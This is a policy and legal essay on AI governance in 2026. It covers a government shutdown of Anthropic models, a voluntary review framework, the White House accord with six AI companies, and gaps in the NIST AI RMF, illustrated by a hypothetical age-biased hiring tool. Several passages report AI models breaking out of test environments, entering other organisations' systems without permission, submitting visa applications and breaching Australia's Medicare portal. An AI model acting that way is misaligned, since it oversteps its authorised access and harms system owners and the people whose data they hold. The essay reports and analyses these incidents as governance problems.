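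The restrictions lasted until the end of June. In the final week, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, the German broadcaster DW reported. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In the letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

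In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of responses, a regulator tries warnings and fines before it takes a product off the market. Here the government went from a few hours of persuasion almost straight to the top of the pyramid. It had few intermediate options because no federal law set safety duties for frontier models that an official could enforce with a fine.

Politics also makes the case harder to interpret. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two were in court over it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary on the shutdown, suggests that officials were less worried about the model than keen to punish the company. The evidence is inconclusive. But when a government acts on secret criteria against a company it is already fighting, people can't tell a safety decision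 from retaliation, so even a sound decision would do little for public trust.

### Was the framework still voluntary?

Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it began on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

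The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. That month Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary "in name only". The Center for American Progress, which published the piece, is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes Trump. Conner argued that the government was in effect licensing new models, because it now set the standards for them, chose who could use them early and decided when companies could release them to the public. He said it was doing this in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

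Before asking whether Conner is right, it helps to separate what the law required from what companies had reason to fear.

| Step | Did the law require it? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing of Fable 5 with the government before launch | No | Took part |
| Suspending foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, under export controls | Complied and shut both models down for everyone |
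| Anthropic's promises on security and future models | No, but the government lifted the controls after Anthropic made them | Agreed |
| Limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 | No, the government requested it | Agreed |

On paper, Conner overstates the case. A licensing law makes it an offence to release a product without approval, and the executive order does not. OpenAI could have refused the government's request. The export controls also came before the framework, so the government was not punishing Anthropic for staying out of it.

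However, a choice can be legally free and still be one that no sensible company would refuse. A developer will take part if doing so reduces its expected loss from a shutdown by more than it costs. Let L be the loss from a shutdown, c the cost of taking part, and p and r the chances of a shutdown for a developer that takes part and one that refuses. The developer takes part if

(r − p)L > c.

If L = 200 and c = 10 (invented numbers), and refusing raises the chance of a shutdown from 0 to 20%, joining saves the developer an expected 40 at a cost of 10. The developer will join whether or not it thinks the review is useful, and Conner's description fits. If r is zero because the government never acts against anyone, joining brings no protection, and the scheme depends on goodwill or other benefits, such as help with security.

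The shutdown made r, the chance of a shutdown for a developer that refuses to take part, look much larger than it had before June. But it also suggested that p, the chance for a developer that takes part, was not zero, since Anthropic had cooperated on testing. If r is 20% and p is 16%, joining reduces a developer's expected loss by only 8, and the developer does better by staying out. Arbitrary enforcement therefore frightens companies without giving them much reason to cooperate.

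The timing of OpenAI's decision fits Conner's argument, though OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway. No developer is publicly known to have refused to take part and released a covered model. Until such a case emerges, the fairest description is that the framework was legally voluntary but came with an unstated threat.

Secrecy matters at least as much for trust as whether participation is compulsory. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating developers could share models with foreign governments. Limits on sharing could affect work like the British tests of Fable 5. The review may well have made some models safer, but people can't base warranted trust on a test whose threshold, method and results are all hidden. Conner's August article adds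 that a president could use such a system to favour friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model.

The Atlantic Council proposes ways to keep the emergency power and limit its abuse. The government would publish the criteria for restricting a model, and companies could appeal. Before an agency shut down a widely used model, it would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Council also recognises that companies may stop voluntarily sharing information if regulators can use it in enforcement against them.

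### The White House accord

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond test environments or entered other organisations' systems without permission. Polls that month found that most Americans thought AI companies were doing too little to prevent harm. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

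Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which later official statements listed under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
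- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

This is a sensible structure. The accord requires outside assessors for every signatory, whereas the AI RMF leaves that choice to users. The board committee also addresses a weakness. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger, but no one could make the executives listen.

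As signed, though, the accord had no deadlines or penalties and created no new legal requirements. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, so patients and hospitals would not learn the findings through the accord. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the text does not specify when or what would prompt this.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution, unlike the accord, has courts to enforce it. A moral obligation can still influence a company if customers, staff or officials will think less of it for breaking its word. They first have to find out, though, and the accord does little to help outsiders detect a breach. The 2023 White House commitments had the same weakness.

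The signatories gave different accounts of how much they had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI, treated it as a success and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A reasonable argument for his position is that the six companies compete fiercely, and a common promise reduces each one's fear that the others will save money by skipping the same checks. But the promises that worked in Han and colleagues' model carried a penalty for breaking them, and the accord has none.

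Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". His statement, like NIST's claim about public trust, leaves out how people would learn that a system is safe.

The choice of overseer may also limit the accord's effect on trust. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Many people already worry that governments put technology companies first, and the donation gives them a reason to be suspicious, though it doesn't show that the money influenced the accord.

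### What the signatories have done since

The government set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It first acted within two weeks of the accord. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model that the company was testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force then told AI companies to report and immediately fix any such behaviour. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

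This goes further than the accord because it tells companies to inform the government as well as their boards. The warning did not name a penalty, but after June companies may have thought of export controls anyway.

The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risks and planned a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules.

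On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to do | Deadline | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 | When all the controls must work |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
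| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 | When it must report |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | When the audit must be finished |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What happens if it doesn't meet |

Setting dates is progress, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. A deadline also seems to have helped with the Seoul commitments. But in early December none of these dates had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would keep the accord. More than two months after the signing, the main results were a reporting instruction and a timetable.

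Oddly, companies must hire an auditor a month before they have to set the minimum standards for their controls. This order could help if auditors advise on the standards, though they would then be checking their own advice. If auditors don't advise, each company will choose the standards it is audited against, and a company with undemanding standards could pass easily, as under Responsible Care's early codes.

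The accord also doesn't settle who is qualified to do the auditing. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who audits the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another auditing firm, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who do poor work. Both firms would gain if only accredited auditors could enter the market, but TRUSTe's skipped checks suggest that their concern has merit.

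### Bills in Congress

Congress could turn parts of these arrangements into law. On the day of the accord, senators blocked a bill with a 45-day access rule, compared with a maximum of 30 days in the executive order. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was among those who objected. House members made further proposals in November.

The Senate failed to pass a binding rule on the same day that the president announced that the companies would police themselves. People who say standards delay law cite this kind of coincidence as evidence, but we can't tell whether the accord lost the bill any votes. Cruz and others might have opposed it anyway, and the House proposals show that some legislators did not think the accord had settled the matter.

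The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft with rules on transparency and security testing for frontier models. Conner describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the power to restrict models. Despite their different interests, he and Anthropic both accept that the government may sometimes need to block a model, and both want Congress to say when and how.

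In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, companies offer more voluntarily when they think a law is likely. The accord came after months of incidents, while a bill was before the Senate, which fits that prediction. If the model is right, the companies' effort in 2027 will depend partly on whether they still think Congress could pass a law.

### Australia's change of course

Australia came closer to binding rules before it stepped back from them. In September 2024 its government published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, with ten "guardrails" on accountability, risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and other matters. At the same time, it proposed a nearly identical list of mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The main difference was that the tenth voluntary guardrail was to engage with the people an organisation's systems affect, whereas under the tenth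 mandatory one, organisations would have had to complete an assessment to show that they had complied with the other nine.

The two lists were meant to work together. A hospital that followed the voluntary standard would have met most of the law's requirements before it took effect, much as British device makers could prepare by following the 2018 code. In the signalling model, the law would have raised the chance of catching a careless hospital while changing little about what a careful one did.

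The government then set the mandatory guardrails aside. Its *National AI Plan* of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. The argument was that privacy, consumer and other laws already cover many harms from AI, and that new rules should wait until someone shows where those laws fall short. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplication, but a gap in the law may go unnoticed until there is an incident.

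In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

The delay in disclosing the breach may affect trust more than the damage itself. Patients can't protect themselves from a breach that nobody has told them about, and the government can't investigate it or warn other agencies. Late disclosure also makes a company's silence about other incidents less reassuring. OpenAI did eventually disclose this one, and a policy that punished every disclosure would encourage companies to hide more. The usual answer is to penalize late reporting more heavily than prompt reporting, which a purely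 voluntary scheme can't easily do.

We don't know whether the mandatory guardrails would have prevented the breach or shortened the delay. Even if the government had gone ahead with them, they might not have been in force by June 2026. They were aimed largely at AI that organisations develop or use in high-risk settings, whereas this agent came from outside and Medicare had not chosen to use it. None of the ten guardrails was mainly a duty to report incidents to the government. The breach is good evidence of a gap in Australia's arrangements, but weaker evidence that the abandoned proposal would have filled it.

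The American accord would not have filled this gap either. Signatories agree to keep their models out of other people's systems, but none of the accord's four layers includes telling a system's owner that a model has broken in. The planned American reporting system would warn the US government, and the Australian government would depend on US officials or the company to pass the warning on.

By November, the Australian government was planning a crackdown on AI in response to the breach. Building on the guardrails it had drafted two years earlier might save time. But to prevent another reporting delay, it would have to add a deadline for reporting incidents and a penalty for missing it, and find a way to apply both to companies based abroad.

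## Legal analysis: what goes unenforced and which laws fill the gaps

Australia's government set aside its mandatory guardrails, arguing that existing laws already cover many harms from AI. American companies can make a similar argument about the AI RMF. NIST can't enforce the framework, but laws on false advertising, negligence and discrimination apply to companies whether or not they use AI.

A hypothetical case shows how much these laws add. A vendor sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and describes it on its website as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". An employer buys the software and automatically rejects anyone who scores below 60. A 54-year-old accountant who meets every requirement for a job scores 41. The software learned from records of earlier hires, most of them young, and gives lower scores to applicants with early graduation dates.

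Critics of voluntary frameworks point to six enforcement gaps, where a framework states an expectation but nobody can detect, punish or remedy a failure to meet it.

| Gap in the AI RMF | What it means for the accountant | Where existing law or practice helps most |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to adopt | The vendor could have ignored the framework | Negligence law, purchasing contracts |
| No pass mark | The vendor can call itself aligned without testing for age bias | Deception law, if the claim is specific |
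| No required outside check | Nobody independent has to examine the software | Certification, audit rights in a contract |
| No reporting | Nobody has to tell her that software scored her | Colorado's notice rules, from January 2027 |
| No penalty | NIST can't fine the vendor | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general |
| No remedy | The framework gives her no compensation or second hearing | Discrimination law |

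### No duty to adopt: what negligence law adds

The vendor could have ignored the AI RMF without breaking any law. But a company that harms someone through carelessness may have to pay damages under the law of negligence. The injured person has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less than reasonable care, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

A voluntary standard can help with the second step, because it is evidence of what a careful company would do. NIST tells users of the AI RMF to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, so a lawyer could ask why the vendor never compared its scores for older and younger applicants. The court doesn't have to accept the framework as the measure of reasonable care, and a vendor that followed it could still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm,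 the court held the tugs' owner liable for not having working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable.

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

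B < PL.

Suppose a test for age bias costs $50,000, there is a 10% chance that the software has a serious bias, and the bias would cost applicants $2 million. PL is $200,000, more than the price of the test, so the vendor should have run it. If the chance were 1%, PL would be $20,000 and skipping the test would be reasonable. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but a vendor that followed the AI RMF would have estimated the likelihood and severity of harms, and its own documents could show that it knew the test was worth running.

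The accountant would nevertheless have a weak negligence claim. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and US courts generally don't make a company compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as a job they didn't get. A patient whose cancer grew because an X-ray tool missed it would have a much stronger claim.

### No pass mark

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) criticises the AI RMF for having no mechanism that turns verifiable evidence into a definite, reproducible result. The criticism supports the paper's case for a rival method, but the weakness is real. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same test results show that the vendor is aligned with the framework, and the framework provides no way to determine which of them is wrong.

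A profile for hiring software could have narrowed the disagreement. NIST gives a hiring profile as an example of how to adapt the AI RMF, but the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) pointed out that NIST supplied no template for any industry. According to NTIA, a Labor Department office was working with partners on a profile for inclusive hiring. That profile was about disability, so it might not have led the vendor to test for age bias.

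Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* that NIST's AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. They did not get this figure by listing AI risks and counting how many NIST covered.

Five researchers read NIST's AI RMF, a British data-protection toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, line by line. They noted every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation carried it out as written, and found 78 such concerns in the AI RMF. They rated each concern for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4, and combined the ratings into four levels of risk. They reported the percentage of concerns in the top two levels, high and extremely high, as the share of risks left unaddressed, so "unaddressed" reflects only the researchers' ratings.

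The percentages also don't match the paper's own counts.

| Document | Concerns found | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |
| British toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |

These counts come from the paper's text because one of its tables swaps the figures for the AI RMF and ALTAI. The corrected shares are almost equal across the three documents, so they don't support the paper's ranking. Madhavan and colleagues repeated the 69.23% figure in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

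Even a correct percentage would be a bad guide to a framework's quality. If NIST fixed all 29 less serious concerns and left the other 49, its score would worsen from 63% to 100%, although the framework would have improved. The workshop slides *Security-First AI Governance* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) state that 60–80% of high-risk vulnerabilities remain unaddressed, but by the study's definition every high-risk concern is unaddressed, so that figure would always be 100%. The slides do acknowledge that the study analysed written frameworks, not what organisations do with them.

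The list of concerns is more useful than the percentages. The researchers agreed closely on what belonged on it, and four outside experts reviewed a sample. Of the 78 concerns about the AI RMF, 32 involved missing steps and 20 involved vague terms, such as "acceptable limits," which the framework doesn't define. The study is about security, but the same vagueness would let the hiring vendor set its own limit on age bias.

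### What the FTC can do about a false claim

The vendor chose to claim that its software was aligned with the AI RMF, but the claim still had to be true because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. The FTC has applied this rule to claims about voluntary standards and about bias.

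| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Schein, dental software | "Industry-standard encryption" of patient data | The method was weaker than the encryption standard NIST recommends | $250,000 settlement in 2016 |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Zero gender or racial bias | The company had no evidence for this | 2025 order against misrepresenting accuracy or bias |
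| accessiBe, website software | Its plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines | It did not do so for all websites | $1 million and a 2025 order against unsupported claims |

The accessiBe case is closest to the vendor's because it involved an automated product and a false claim to meet guidelines written by a private body. The FTC didn't have to show that any law required websites to meet those guidelines.

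The FTC could check all three claims against something definite. It could find out which encryption Schein used and ask IntelliVision for the evidence behind its claim of zero gender or racial bias. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the FTC used NIST's test results to dispute IntelliVision's claims about accuracy, noting that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested.

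A claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is much harder to disprove. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC published by the think tank TechFreedom, treats it as settled that deception law covers express, falsifiable claims about AI. The vendor's claim would be false if the vendor had never opened the framework, but arguably true if it had only written a policy. The FTC could argue that employers would take the claim to mean the vendor had tested for bias, but no known case has established this. Regulators can use deception law to punish a company for falsely saying it passed a test, but not to create the test.

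State officials can bring similar cases. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold generative AI to hospitals, over error rates that the state said were probably inaccurate. Investigators could check the company's claims because it had advertised specific numbers.

The accountant would gain little from an FTC case, because individuals can't sue under the FTC Act and she wasn't the vendor's customer. The money from Schein went into a fund for affected customers, with anything left over going to the Treasury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *As If a 20-Year Consent Order Wasn’t Enough Fun* (2016) explains. Those customers were dental practices, not the patients whose data they held. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can negotiate a payment. Penalties are heavier if the company breaks the resulting order.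 In the signalling model, F, the penalty for a false claim, is therefore small the first time.

The chance of getting caught also depends on what the FTC pursues. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that earlier initiatives mostly concerned claims about what AI could do, whereas this one concerns companies that alter their systems' outputs. Arnold & Porter (2026) say it targets companies that steer outputs towards objectives they haven't disclosed. A vendor that adjusted its scores to reduce age bias would be wise to tell customers, although it isn't clear that the FTC would object to the adjustment.

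### No required outside check: what ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

NIST leaves organisations to judge when a system's risks are unacceptable. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that a regulator should ideally review the evidence and decide. The paper proposes this only for advanced, high-risk AI, which would exclude most hiring software. The main private alternative is certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO and its partner body, the IEC, published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The vendor hires a certification body, since ISO does not certify anyone, and a national accreditation body can check that certifier's competence. Since 2025 a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these certifiers. This partly answers the question of who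 audits the auditors, which Schellman's chief executive raised about the White House accord.

To get a certificate, the vendor first chooses which parts of its business to include. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It then records which of 38 listed controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The auditor starts by reading these documents to see whether the vendor is ready. In a second stage, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether people do what the documents describe. The vendor has to correct any serious failure before it receives the certificate, which usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

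A vendor could pass the audit with software that treats older applicants unfairly. Suppose its procedure calls for an annual bias test and lets product managers choose which groups to compare. They compare men with women, find a difference within the vendor's own limit, and file a report. The auditor finds a procedure, a test and a report. A good auditor might ask why the vendor hadn't considered age, but the standard does not set a maximum error rate or difference between groups.

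In product certification, unlike management-system certification, a laboratory tests the product itself against fixed limits. For example, it might test whether a kettle gives people electric shocks. International rules for certifiers forbid companies from putting a management-system mark on a product, or using the mark in any other way that suggests the product has passed.

Workday, a large maker of software for managing staff, shows how companies present these checks. Workday (2025) announced on 12 June that it had achieved ISO 42001 "accreditation" (strictly, certification, since accreditation is for certifiers) and an independent attestation that it was aligned with the AI RMF. Schellman did the ISO audit, and the security firm Coalfire evaluated the company against the AI RMF. Workday wrote that the results "validate our commitment" to responsible AI, including fairness testing. "Commitment"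 fairly describes what such audits examine, but a customer could easily read it as a claim about the software's results. The AI RMF attestation is harder to interpret than the ISO certificate because NIST has no official scheme for assessors and no pass mark.

Less than four weeks earlier, a federal judge had let a lawsuit against Workday go forward on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. According to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege that the company's tools screened out older people. McCann (2026) reported in January 2026, in *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature*, that the court had authorised notices to people who might join. These are allegations, and they concern applications made before the certificates were issued. A court could find that Workday's software was fair or unfair without contradicting either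 auditor, because neither was assessing whether it was fair.

Dayforce, another maker of such software, has announced that it obtained the same two checks as Workday, according to HRTech Cube's *Dayforce Advances Trustworthy AI Through Independent Validation*. Certificates like these give employers reason to think that someone at the company is responsible for AI risks, but to find out whether the software rejects qualified older applicants, employers have to ask for the test results.

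### No reporting: Colorado's new rules

The accountant may never learn that software scored her. Without that information, she can't complain, and the vendor may not discover its mistake.

Colorado will require employers to tell her. Its 2024 AI Act would have gone further. According to LawFuel, it required annual impact assessments and risk-management programmes aligned with the AI RMF or ISO 42001, and it gave companies that followed such a framework a defence in court. None of this took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced the whole law in May. Articles that describe Colorado as rewarding use of the AI RMF are therefore out of date.

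The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. If the accountant lived in Colorado, the employer would have to tell her beforehand that it was using automated technology. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to describe the software's role in plain language and tell her how to find out which product it had used and what kinds of data went into it.

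She could also correct wrong information and ask for a review by a trained person with the power to overturn the decision. That person would have to look at the evidence and not simply accept the score. This could well get her an interview, but both rights are limited. The employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that had rejected 5,000 applicants might argue that it couldn't review them all. The right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions. She could correct a wrong graduation date, but couldn't demand that the software stop lowering her score because of an accurate one.

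Only the attorney general can enforce these notice and review duties, and companies usually have 60 days to cure a violation before facing action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little extra staff, enforcement will probably depend on complaints. From January 2028, the attorney general must publish the number of enforcement actions and cure periods each year.

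The law exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration from these duties, so it would do little for a patient if an X-ray tool missed their cancer.

### Safe harbours and the paperwork objection

With the 2024 law gone, Colorado has no safe harbour based on the AI RMF. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes the 60-day cure period as its replacement. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers the loss of the defences less significant than it appears, partly because Colorado also removed the duty of care against which companies would have used them. The new law states that complying with it is no defence to breaking any other law.

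Texas still refers to NIST. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect in January 2026. It prohibits people from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a user of the system or anyone else who believes there has been a violation
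- through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail
- by following state agencies' guidelines
- through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

Only the fourth route requires a framework. The safe harbour is therefore much narrower than suggested by the common summary that Texas protects companies that follow NIST. Full compliance with the AI RMF would protect a vendor only if its own review found the violation, and a vendor could qualify through testing without following the framework.

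Some safe harbours do reward paperwork, as critics object. Suppose a safe harbour saves the vendor 50 in expected penalties. A written programme costs 10, and a programme with tests good enough to find the age bias costs 40. If a court accepts either, the vendor gains 40 from the written programme and 10 from the one with tests, so it will choose the written one. It will run the tests if the court accepts nothing less, because the written programme would then lose it 10. The vendor's choice therefore depends on what counts as substantial compliance, which courts have had little time to decide.

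The Texas law is better than this in one way, because it rewards companies for finding problems. A company may avoid testing if it fears the results, and the defence reduces that fear. But read literally, the defence doesn't require a company to fix what it found or compensate anyone. Colorado's repealed version was better on this point, because it would have required companies both to cure the violation and to comply with a recognised framework.

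Protecting a company that discovers its own intentional discrimination is also strange. A large company could discover that one manager had intentionally discriminated without its knowledge, but the accountant's rejection was an accident, so the Texas ban would not apply to it. Under the law, an unequal effect on a protected group isn't enough to prove intent. The safe harbour therefore leaves the accountant no worse off, but only because the ban doesn't protect her anyway. The safe harbour doesn't protect the vendor against claims under other laws.

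A defence at least gives a company a reason to open its files to a court, which could work as an audit after the event. In Texas this will happen only if the attorney general brings a case, because individuals can't sue under the Act. The attorney general can also demand the measurements a company uses to judge its system and any limitations it knows about, which a vendor that had tested its software would be able to provide.

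### A remedy for the accountant

Discrimination law offers the accountant her best chance of compensation, and it doesn't depend on any AI framework. In 2023 iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The settlement money was for rejected applicants, whereas Schein's payment went to its customers.

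The accountant's case is harder because nobody programmed the invented vendor's software to reject people over a certain age. She would have to argue that it has a disparate impact, meaning that it puts older people at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. Courts disagree on whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, make this argument. The federal government is also less likely to bring such a case for her, since an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

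She may also have trouble holding the vendor liable, because the employer made the decision. In *Mobley*, the judge ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs could pursue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software. Colorado's new law is clearer. A developer can be liable under state discrimination law for its share of the fault if the employer used the software as the developer intended. Unlike the AI RMF, this liability gives a vendor a financial reason to test for age bias.

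### Purchasing contracts

The employer is in a better position than the accountant because it can refuse to buy. Its contract could turn NIST's recommendations into duties. It could require the vendor to test for age bias before each release, share the results, let an outside auditor examine the software, report errors within ten days and refund the price if the vendor fails to do so. Such a contract could fill five of the six gaps, at least between the two companies.

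Government contracts show how strong this can be. NIST publishes security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive government information, and federal agencies write them into contracts. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet such requirements in contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. A former employee had reported the alleged failures under the False Claims Act. The Act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, so insiders who know of a false claim have a reason to report it. In the signalling model, this raises q, the chance of catching a false claim, without extra inspectors.

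Private contracts are often weaker. A small employer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, which may limit what the vendor has to pay. The employer may also not want to test the product closely, since a bad result would be evidence against it in a discrimination case. The accountant is not a party to the contract, so she normally can't enforce it.

Contracts can weaken the incentives that other laws create. For example, a vendor might insist that an employer cover the vendor's losses if an applicant sues. Colorado's new law voids such clauses where they would protect a company from the consequences of its own discriminatory acts, though either side can still buy insurance.

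### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The EU AI Act connects standards to law differently. It sets binding requirements in general terms. For example, high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, must have an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. If the Commission finds the resulting standard suitable, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, and the document becomes a harmonised standard.

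A vendor that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. The vendor can ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that it meets the law. The presumption can be challenged, so an authority could still act against the vendor if it found that the software rejected qualified older applicants.

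The vendor's software must be accurate enough, but following the standard is only one voluntary way to show that it is. A good standard would also supply the pass mark that the AI RMF lacks, for example by specifying how to measure differences between age groups. It would not add an outside check, because makers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance under the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide this presumption. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a separate quality-management standard for the Act, which regulates products and the risks they pose to people. The two bodies missed their 2025 deadline. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation. A vendor that follows a draft may be well prepared, but it gets no presumption until the *Official Journal*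 publishes the standard's reference.

### Does liability make companies promise less?

If the vendor had said nothing about the AI RMF, the FTC would have had no false claim to pursue. Some people therefore warn that punishing companies for broken promises discourages them from making promises.

Penalties for broken promises could deter even an honest company from making them. Suppose a vendor considers promising to test every release for age bias. The promise would bring in sales worth 30, and the tests would cost 15. If a careful vendor still has a 10% chance of missing a test by mistake, and the penalty is 200, the expected penalty is 20. The vendor would lose 5 by making the promise, so it stays silent. If the law punished only companies that hid a missed test or refused to put it right, the honest vendor would expect almost no penalty and would gain about 15.

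The evidence from AI companies is ambiguous about whether enforcement leads them to promise less. Many of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined already contained phrases like "may consider" before California made it possible to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. Fear of those fines can't explain that wording. After California's change, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but its new policy refers to competitors, so competition is at least as likely a cause as the fines. No known study has measured the effect of enforcement on what companies promise.

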